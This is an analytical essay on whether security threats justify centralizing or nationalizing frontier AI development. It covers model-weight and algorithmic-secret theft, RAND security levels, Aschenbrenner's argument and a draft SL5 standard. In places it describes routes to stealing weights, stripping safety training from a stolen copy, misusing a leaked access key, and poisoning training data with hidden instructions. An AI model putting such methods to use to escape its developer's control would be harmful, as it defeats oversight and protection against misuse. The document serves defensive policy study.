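# Security arguments for centralizing or nationalizing frontier AI development

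## Background: what is protected, from whom, and what centralizing means

Frontier AI development means training the most capable AI models. A small number of companies do most of it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. Since 2024, some writers and officials have argued that private companies cannot protect their most advanced models from the intelligence services of major states, and that the work should therefore move into a government project or classified facilities. People call this "centralizing" or "nationalizing" AI, or a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the secret American program that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War.

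Whether security concerns justify centralizing frontier AI development depends on what a thief would take, how capable the thief is, how well the labs guard their work now, and which of several quite different changes a word like "nationalize" refers to.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A frontier AI lab is a company or institute that trains frontier models. Rivals would like to have much of what such a lab holds, but the security argument mostly concerns its model weights and the unpublished methods behind them.

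Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A frontier model's weights fill a file measured in terabytes, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Theft is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND whose vocabulary most of this debate uses, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

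The thief also escapes the developer's control. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can monitor customers and cut them off. Someone with a private copy can't be monitored or cut off, and can remove the safety training. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI, did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, according to its director's February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

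Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights, because the developer can cut off unauthorized access but can't disable a stolen copy. In spring 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, outside their assigned work. They took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

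The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Leaks have occurred separately from theft, and RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The absence of documented thefts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never hears of the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they know about.

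Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods by which a lab trains better models with the same computing power. They are very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, cites an estimate that better methods alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of these methods run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a few sentences, and a method's importance seems to have little connection to how hard it is to implement. The report's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

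Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, but only that model, which becomes outdated. A stolen training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang would probably want the weights, while a state with its own AI industry has a use for both.

Model weights and algorithmic secrets need different protection. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and off everyone's laptop, let staff use them only through software that makes copying hard, and cap the rate at which data can leave the machines. Because the weights take up several terabytes, a cap makes them slow to steal and gives defenders time to notice. A cap does not protect an algorithmic secret that can be told in a sentence. These secrets sit in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of current and former staff,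 and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human spying as the gravest threat to them. Their report lists the attack methods that apply to weights and adds several that would hardly threaten a large file, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or coaxing details out of a researcher in conversation. Its main remedy is to limit how much any one person knows.

A lab might reasonably guard its weights more tightly than its methods, or the reverse. But it can't protect the two entirely separately, because a copy of the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

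### Attackers and the five security levels

RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including untargeted mass attacks by better hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
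| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover |
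| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

The scale grades operations, not countries. The strongest intelligence services can run more than a hundred SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. Whether a lab needs SL5 therefore depends on how badly a major state wants what it has. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL4 might be enough for a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets. The security argument for a government project depends on frontier labs being near the top of that list, now or soon. That seems a fair assumption if the models become as important as the labs expect.

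"State-proof" security is shorthand for SL5, but the term overstates RAND's claim. RAND wrote that a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. The cautious wording reflects disagreement among RAND's experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 requires, among other measures, protection equal to that for the most sensitive American secrets, and RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet meet its requirements.

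The scale is also becoming outdated, because it measures an attacker by headcount and budget, and AI has made both poorer guides to what an attacker can do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases of people misusing the company's own models, describes attackers who work faster and across more targets with fewer resources. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* makes the stronger claim that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, more people now threaten a lab built to SL3 than in 2024. States still hold the advantages that do not depend on skill, such as legal cover, physical agents and the power to tap communications.

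### Where the labs stand

Some labs do not say publicly which attackers they can stop, and others make unsupported claims, so outsiders have to estimate. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working out how American labs could reach SL5, judged in the talk *Security* that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much lower. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reviewed what each company had published and reached slightly lower estimates. It accepted Google DeepMind's claim to SL2, guessed that OpenAI was a little above that, and found it very implausible that xAI was safe from any motivated non-state thief, as the company claimed. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, placed frontier companies broadly at SL3.

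For comparison, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* placed most labs between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024. These estimates are guesses by different people, so they are weak evidence for the trend they suggest, a change of less than one level in two years. None of them puts any lab at SL5, which is the point that matters for the argument.

Anthropic's published policy shows more exactly what SL3 leaves out. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its "ASL-3" security standard covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It also covers state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that build a new attack specifically for Anthropic. The policy anticipated a higher standard for later models, to protect against theft by states. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026.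 According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company now considers some of its old commitments sensible only if competitors match them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another analysis of the revision, notes that the revised policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which gives the main reasons as better protection for the weights and better alignment (making the model's aims match its developers'). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, but the decision suggests that Anthropic did not think its security was good enough.

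There are no comparable estimates for algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers may already have the measures in the lower levels they define. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart helps to lead, expects in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the present path labs will probably not reach SL5, the highest security level, before AI systems automate AI research.

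### The vocabulary of classified work

Classification is a legal status. American officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the harm that disclosure could do, and passing it on without permission can be a crime. A company can fire or sue an employee who gives away its secrets, but it cannot classify anything on its own authority.

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a certain level. Applicants in the United States report their debts, foreign contacts and much else that a blackmailer could use. Investigators then check the answers, sometimes interview friends and relatives, and may require a polygraph test. This can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Even with a clearance, people may see only the classified information they need for their jobs.

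A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building for handling highly classified material. It typically has thick walls to prevent eavesdropping, guards at the door, and a ban on phones, cameras and fitness trackers. Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND report, told AI Frontiers that SL5 does not require putting a whole company in a SCIF, because most lab work does not require direct access to the full weights. That reasoning is less reassuring for algorithmic secrets, which far more of the staff know. For those, the strictest level in the 2026 report, which Nevo also co-wrote, rules out remote work.

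An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world. It closes the ordinary route for a remote hacker, but RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the known methods of attack, and someone always has to carry data in and out. An air gap also has a commercial drawback, since the model cannot serve customers over the internet.

Compartmentalization divides work so that each person knows only what the task requires. In its mildest form, a team keeps sensitive results to itself. At the strictest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Compartmentalization limits what a spy inside the organization can take, but does little to keep spies out.

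### Number of projects, ownership and working conditions

The Manhattan Project was a single government-run program whose scientists worked under military secrecy, many of them behind the fences of Los Alamos in New Mexico. A project can easily have some of these features without the others, but people who call for a "national project" in AI tend to group them together, perhaps because of that example.

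Centralization means reducing the number of frontier projects in a country or alliance to one, whoever owns it. Private owners can move in that direction without government help, as Google did in 2023 when it merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Another part of the industry is already fully centralized under private ownership, since ASML, a publicly traded Dutch company, is the world's only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

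Nationalization means government ownership or direct command, whether of one project or several. The United States government owns both Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, and it set up Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a rival. Government ownership also does not require secrecy. Fermilab belongs to the same federal department as those two laboratories and publishes its particle physics research openly.

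Private-sector companies can work under classified conditions (cleared staff, SCIFs and compartments) while competing with one another. Lockheed Martin and its rivals in the arms industry have done so for decades as publicly traded companies. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, AI labs increasingly handle classified information in their work with government agencies, and a company without the means to vet its people cannot bid for classified contracts or see secret threat reports that would help it defend itself. But training a flagship model under classified conditions would be a much larger step than having a cleared team work on a government contract.

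Evidence for one of these changes is not necessarily evidence for the others. If algorithmic secrets leak through conversation, that is a reason to vet people and divide up what they know, but it does not show whether a country should have one lab or five. A change of owner affects security only through the money, legal powers or working rules that the new owner brings.

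## The argument that private labs cannot keep their work from hostile states

The security case for moving frontier AI under government direction runs in five steps:

1. Frontier AI will decide military competition between states.
2. Hostile states will therefore make stealing it a top priority.
3. Private labs cannot stop a state that does so.
4. A government can.
5. So frontier AI development must move under government direction.

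Only claims 3 and 4, about who can stop the theft, concern security. The claim that AI will decide wars is a forecast about technology, which a person can accept without a view on how well the labs guard their files. The claim that states will try to steal AI is a forecast about what foreign intelligence services will want.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Even if private labs would fail alone and a government would succeed, the government could provide what the labs lack, such as threat reports, vetting and guards, and leave them in private hands. The argument needs the stronger premise that private labs would fail even with government help.

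Some people reach the same conclusion without relying on any claims about lab security. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to oligarchs controlling what he considers a weapon of mass destruction.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of the security argument. He had criticized OpenAI's security in an internal memo, and the company later fired him, allegedly for leaking. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he described artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental work, as a real possibility by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, by 2030.

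Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of even a few months might decide a war. He expected that once foreign governments understood this, every intelligence agency would make AI its top priority and do whatever it took to get into the labs. He doubted that China's leaders had understood it yet. He called this the "saving grace", because the labs only had to stay ahead of a spying effort that was still growing.

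He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just before such models began to speed up the field. A country that stole it could run many copies and catch up immediately, even from far behind. Both countries would then race, with no time to spend on safety.

But in 2024 he considered algorithmic secrets the more urgent problem, because the labs were already working out the methods that later models would use. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold (half an order of magnitude) each year. The estimate RAND cites is nearly the same. A country that kept two years of such progress to itself would in effect have ten times the computing power, and four years would give it a hundred times. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

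The calculation assumes that rivals don't find the methods themselves, but sometimes they do. DeepSeek published three fairly simple techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025).

Aschenbrenner based his claim that private labs could not stop a state mostly on how poor their security was. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Thousands of people across the labs knew the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Microsoft, a far larger company, regularly lost data to state hackers. This is evidence of the labs' security in 2024, but it doesn't show how well they could protect their work if they tried. Aschenbrenner also gave a counterexample, the trading firm Jane Street and its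 rivals, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thought private companies could probably defend themselves against ordinary industrial espionage.

For a top-priority attack, Aschenbrenner relied on the estimate of one unnamed security expert, who told him that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its first priority. Getting the chance down to single digits would require "more or less, a government project". Aschenbrenner listed measures that he thought state-proof security would need, including air-gapped data centers, SCIFs for all research staff and approval from several people before any code runs. But he did not give the expert's reasoning, and the estimate covers only weights, not the algorithmic secrets he thought more urgent. Some of RAND's experts were more pessimistic and doubted that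 any system could stop such an attack.

Aschenbrenner trusted a government because of its powers and experience. It can vet people intensively, imprison leakers and put troops around a data center, and it has the National Security Agency (NSA), its codebreaking and signals intelligence service. He conceded that the government "does not have a perfect track record", but he did not weigh that record. His own list of successful state attacks includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the American government and the infiltration of an air-gapped atomic weapons program. To support the argument, he would need to compare how often governments and well-defended companies fail against the same attacker, and the only such comparison he offered was the expert's guess.

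In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in the series, Aschenbrenner argued for a government project to establish a proper chain of command over superintelligence, a common approach to safety, and an alliance that could stop the technology from spreading. He wrote that security alone was "in some sense" a sufficient reason, because the other goals depend on it. If China can copy the weights, the United States has no lead, and without a lead it has no time to spend on safety. China would not follow the American lab's precautions either.

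This shows that someone has to stop the theft, but not that the government has to run the labs. Aschenbrenner's wording shifts on that point. In the security essay, he wrote that adequate protection would be possible only "with government help". In the later one, he called for extensive cooperation from the intelligence agencies and concluded from this that a government project was necessary.

His idea of a project is fairly loose, which narrows the gap. He did not think it had to mean literal nationalization. The government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the two might form a joint venture with the cloud companies. But he also expected the leading labs to merge. His reason for combining their scientists and chips was to win the race, and he gave no argument that a merger would help protect secrets.

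Aschenbrenner described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". He predicted that officials would grow frightened as AI improved, that the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs might well be the trigger, and that there would be some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure location. But he also recommended the project, calling it the only sane option and urging an early start. He dismissed the worry that strict security would slow the labs, arguing that keeping most of a lead is better than losing all of it. His forecast could come true if officials merely believed the argument's premises, but his recommendation depends on those premises being true.

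### The Commission and Gladstone AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They asked Congress for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a "DX" rating for AI supplies. DX is the Pentagon's highest priority rating and obliges suppliers to fill orders with that rating first.

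The recommendation does not mention theft, clearances or secrecy, and it leaves the companies in private hands. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said that it had to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. His stated reason was that the United States should get there first. The Commission's vote shows that a bipartisan panel accepted the military premise, but the recommendation contains no evidence about whether private labs can keep secrets.

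Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks the nuclear analogy has become more influential than any other and is misdirecting policy.

The main finding of an April 2025 report by Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, is that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party's intelligence services have access. They spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, special forces veterans and people who had run hacking operations for governments. They also toured a working AI data center with some of the veterans.

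There is less evidence for that finding than one would expect from the number of interviews. A former defense official with long counterintelligence experience told Harris and Harris that the labs were almost certainly severely penetrated. Harris and Harris themselves inferred that secrets this easy to steal have probably been stolen already, and that the United States should therefore assume China has them all.

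The evidence that the labs can be breached is much better. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights. The researcher said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months. A special forces operator thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key part of a data center, and one data center's security lead said reopening after such a strike would take at least six months, though this would be sabotage rather than theft. Public cases also show Chinese spying on AI companies. In one, a former Google engineer passed trade secrets to Chinese firms.

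Insiders had told Harris and Harris in an earlier investigation that state hackers were regularly stealing leading models' weights. If that is true, the public record, which contains no confirmed theft, is badly incomplete. But Harris and Harris do not identify the thefts, and they redacted much of the report, so outsiders can't check the claim. An official's confident opinion is some evidence, particularly since officials see cases that never become public, but it covers every lab at once without a documented case for each.

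One of their sources, another former OpenAI researcher, also raised the possibility that the labs could do better and choose not to. The researcher guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger but expected the government to do little about bad security, and feared that good security would make them lose the race. If so, a rule that bound every lab equally would remove much of the problem without changing who owns the labs. Aschenbrenner had made a similar point when he called lab security a tragedy of the commons, in which each company gains by neglecting what all of them need.

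Harris and Harris leave open what form a government project should take and don't conclude that the government must take over the labs. For the meantime, they recommend steps such as regular threat briefings and direct NSA help with the labs' software security. They also doubt that a government project would be secure by default. If it were built from today's components, its data centers could contain Chinese sabotage devices, and it would have to decide what to do about the many foreign researchers on whom the labs depend. Their report therefore gives stronger support to the claim that labs can't stop a hostile state today than to the claim that a government could.

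### The electricity objection

Modern war depends on electricity, steel, computing and the internet, but no government ran a Manhattan Project for any of them. These technologies spread fast, and governments mostly bought them like any other customer. AI's military importance therefore doesn't by itself make a national project inevitable, or even likely.

According to this objection, governments protect their military lead without owning these industries. Private companies make the general inputs in the open, and the state guards the last few steps. Many countries understand jet engines, but they can't build a B-2 bomber without its blueprints and the engineers who know how to use them. If AI works the same way, a government could protect the data, tools and plans that turn a general model into a weapon, without restricting the models themselves. Nuclear weapons, where governments control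 most of the supply chain, would then be the exception.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) similarly expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology and not a "wonder weapon", and they think an attempt to keep knowledge of it secret would probably fail. Martell was the first chief digital and AI officer at the Department of Defense. Both still want expensive models protected from theft, but they do not accept the case for centralizing development.

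The best reply is that weights are easier to steal than power stations. A spy who learned how a generator worked still had to build one, but stolen weights work as soon as the thief has enough chips, and the thief can add military data and tools. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, the thief would not need to adapt the model for military use, because a model that does AI research is already useful to a rival. The disagreement is then about how much of a model's military value is in the weights and how much is in what people build around them. In 2024 the surrounding software added a lot. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the tasks in a test of real programming problems, and software that let it act as an agent raised that to between 14 and 23 percent. The objection gets weaker as models do more by themselves.

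In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that they have seen no credible account of how today's light regulation could last. They expect governments to get more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. That seems likely, but greater involvement could fall far short of a national project. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit worried about human extinction from AI, also consider an American national project unacceptably dangerous. They rate its risks of war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule as high, and its risk of misuse as low.

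### Two labs and a secret about encryption

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about a discovery that a foreign intelligence service would very much want (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

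Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it described two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One badly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

The December findings support the premise that frontier AI matters militarily, but they weaken the comparison with electricity. The companies were testing their own models and had not built a weapon or received secret military data. The result was serious enough that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

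The episode gives less evidence about whether private labs can keep such a secret. Neither company has reported a leak, but a spy service that had the findings would have good reason to keep quiet. Like algorithmic secrets, the findings may also be hard to guard because a researcher could memorize the central idea of a mathematical attack and leave with it. And if two labs found weaknesses separately, a third might as well. The companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Secrecy mainly gives people time to replace the encryption, and both companies plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

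In a statement on December 2, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. They made this assessment in consultation with the companies, promised closer partnership with AI developers, and did not propose to take over any lab. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations of what AI could do to push Washington toward a government project. After this one, Washington chose to work with the private labs, though his forecast still has until 2028 to come true.

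## What state-proof security requires and which parts only a government can supply

Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert thought that only something close to a government project could keep the weights from a state that made stealing them its first priority. The most detailed public account of what such protection requires is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft rulebook for labs that want to reach SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it with security staff from the frontier labs, data center operators and former officials, including a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA.

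The first version has 43 controls (individual security requirements) in 10 families, which add to the catalog of controls that American agencies already use. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, so a lab that met all 43 would still have much to do. The company decides which models need this protection. The controls are written mainly for a lab that has almost fully automated its own research.

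### Buildings and guards

The building rules come from the American government's manual for SCIFs. Any machine that can reach a protected model or secret has to be in a room built to that standard, with shielding to keep anyone outside from picking up its electronic emissions. People enter through a mantrap, a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following a colleague in. At least two fully vetted people must be present at all times.

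A company can buy nearly all of this, but not government accreditation. The government accredits real SCIFs, whereas the draft lets a lab's own security chief certify the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

RAND's list of attack methods also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. Private guards can deal with break-ins, and American commercial nuclear power plants already employ armed guards under federal rules. No company can hold off an army, but an army's attack on a data center on American soil would start a war, and the armed forces would respond regardless of who owned the building.

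### Chips and suppliers

A lab can encrypt its weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. The draft therefore requires AI chips to keep their own keys, run only approved code, encrypt what they send each other and resist physical tampering. They must also block the host computer from reading their memory, even when an attacker fully controls that computer.

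Today's chips don't provide state-proof security. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the memory protection depends on the host's processor, and commercial security guarantees don't cover physical attacks. Chipmakers have to design stronger protections into a chip before manufacturing starts, so a lab that wants them must negotiate years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

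Attackers can also alter chips during production, installing a back door that bypasses every other defense. A company can inspect samples and spread its orders over several suppliers. The government has additional resources, including a list of trusted chip suppliers that only its own contractors can use. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also recommends that the government release anti-tampering technology it has so far withheld as too sensitive. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that the Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage buying parts from China.

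Government ownership would do little about any of this, because a government project would need the same chips from the same factories, and redesigning the chips would take just as long.

### Networks and software

The draft requires all work on protected models to take place on an air-gapped network. The network can link several sites over encrypted lines, including ordinary city offices if they meet the building rules. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

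The weights are allowed only in "weight enclaves" inside this network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers work in the wider network outside the enclaves, where they and AI models running experiments can try out unreviewed code in confined environments. This arrangement is meant to keep research moving, though how much these restrictions slow a lab is disputed.

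The last defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. If a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes per second, copying the weights out would take about 230 days, even if nobody noticed. At four bytes per token, the same link could still carry 25,000 tokens of text per second, which is plenty for a research team.

Thiergart and colleagues point out that the limit works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than its weights. A popular public service could easily break that condition. One producing a trillion tokens a day would send out about four terabytes of text, twice the size of the model in this example. To stay under the limit, the lab would need more than 460 enclaves, each with its own copy of the weights to guard.

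The same limit makes it hard to spread one training run across distant data centers. Large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible.

A company could build most of this itself. The government could add NSA-certified encryption devices, which it reserves for itself and its contractors. It could also help search for flaws in the labs' software. Some labs have billions of lines of code, and Nevo wants the NSA to share its techniques for auditing code on that scale.

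Training data and other outside material can carry hidden instructions or deliberately planted errors, so the draft requires labs to screen everything that comes in. Thiergart and colleagues say that no existing method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker's work. Governments haven't solved this research problem either, so nationalizing the labs would not fix it.

### Staff

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a questionnaire modeled on the government's clearance form. People at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. The lab repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months, and no one acting alone can carry out a sensitive operation on the weights.

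Private companies are weakest at vetting and monitoring staff. They can check only what the law lets a private employer see, which excludes intelligence files, and laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely they can monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private imitation of a clearance program, but they leave open whether it is good enough for SL5 without government involvement.

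In another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe three ways the government could help vet lab staff. It could grant clearances to staff whose work matters nationally, even without a federal contract, but only citizens would qualify and the process is slow. It could investigate people for ties to foreign intelligence without giving them a clearance, which might cover foreign researchers but would need new legal authority. Or it could check names submitted by a lab against security databases and return only a pass or fail.

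The third method has precedents. American port workers go through such checks, and so did staff at chemical plants, where screening against the terrorist watchlist found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But databases hold only what is already known about a person, so they would probably miss a researcher with a clean record who started selling secrets after being hired.

### The machines that serve the model

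RAND assumed in a 2024 report that commercial models have to be available online, which makes them hard to isolate. One partial remedy is confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts a model's weights only inside a sealed area that the machine's operator can't look into. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls confidential computing a promising part of a system for protecting weights.

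RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, proposes a building designed for one job, to run a trained model under SL5 protection. It relies on partitioning (splitting the system into parts that can barely interact) and on data diodes, which are links that carry signals in one direction only. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fiber and nothing but a detector at the other. A request to a center built this way would travel roughly as follows:

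1. The request arrives at an outer part of the system, which never holds the weights. A hacker who takes over this part still has no weights to steal.
2. It crosses a data diode to the inner part, where the model runs. A malicious request could get in this way, but nothing can come back out along the same link, because the hardware can't send in that direction.
3. The model computes its answer on machines with fixed software and no other connection to the outside.
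4. The answer leaves through a second diode that points outward. This is the only electronic way out, so the designers can concentrate their checks and speed limits there.

RAND would use formal methods (mathematical proof) to show that the rules for passing data between the parts allow only what the designers intended. Such proofs are practical only for a small system, so the design leaves out every feature the job doesn't need. Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They accepted delays and interruptions in service, custom equipment and very few people on site, and they thought adding controls to a general-purpose data center had limited upside.

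According to RAND, builders could construct such a center today with proven technology. This assessment sounds far more optimistic than the draft standard because the two cover different work. RAND's center would run a finished model on fixed software, while a lab has to train new models, change its code every day and let hundreds of researchers experiment. The center would also do little to protect algorithmic secrets.

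RAND recommends the design for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use. The next step is to develop the design in detail and build prototypes, so the claim that it would work at full scale is still untested.

### How long it would take

Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for 2028 or 2029. They want labs to do the slow work in advance, mostly new buildings, new chips and a staff-vetting operation, so that a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Harris and Harris also think that security can't be added afterwards and that the essential infrastructure takes years. They want a new data center built for the purpose.

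Even that may be too late for the models that need it most, since OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028.

Nationalizing the labs would not obviously speed this up, because the government can give priority to a private company's orders as well as its own. A government project might well be slower if it had to set up a new organization and get security clearances for its staff before building started.

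### Who can supply what

| Component | A company can buy or build | A company can do with government help | Only a state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and guards | SCIF-grade rooms, mantraps, armed private guards | Independent accreditation of secure rooms | Defense against a military attack |
| Chips and suppliers | Contracts for safer chips, inspections, several suppliers | Trusted suppliers, anti-tampering technology, warnings about compromised parts | Bans on suspect imports |
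| Networks and software | Air gap, weight enclaves, limits on outgoing data | NSA-certified encryption, tests by state hackers | Disrupting the attacker's own networks |
| Staff | Interviews, monitoring, two-person rules | Clearances, checks against intelligence files | Prison for leakers, surveillance of foreign spies |
| Serving the model | Confidential computing, partitioning, data diodes | Shared test sites, tests by state hackers | Nothing specific to this part |

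The value of the measures in the middle column depends on the quality of the government's help. Government hackers can imitate a hostile state better than a hired firm can because they can draw on classified intelligence and take longer. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, spent eight months testing one government agency's defenses, while commercial tests usually last two or three months. But Mitch and colleagues report that the government's testing teams are short of staff, that CISA lost some of its testers in 2025, and that labs may not want officials inside their networks. Their interviewees also complained that official threat warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were involved.

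Official standards also have gaps. Mitch and colleagues compared them with the measures RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 and found no detailed standard for several, including monitoring who interacts with the weights. In July 2026, NIST, the federal standards agency, published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which describes the threats to AI data centers but so far offers only basic recommendations. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for federal baselines for cyber and physical security.

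The measures in the last column require a government, but not government ownership of the lab. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. The FBI investigates spying on private companies, as in the case of the former Google engineer. Harris and Harris want security tied to offensive counterintelligence that disrupts rivals' projects. No company may lawfully do that, but intelligence agencies could do it for private labs.

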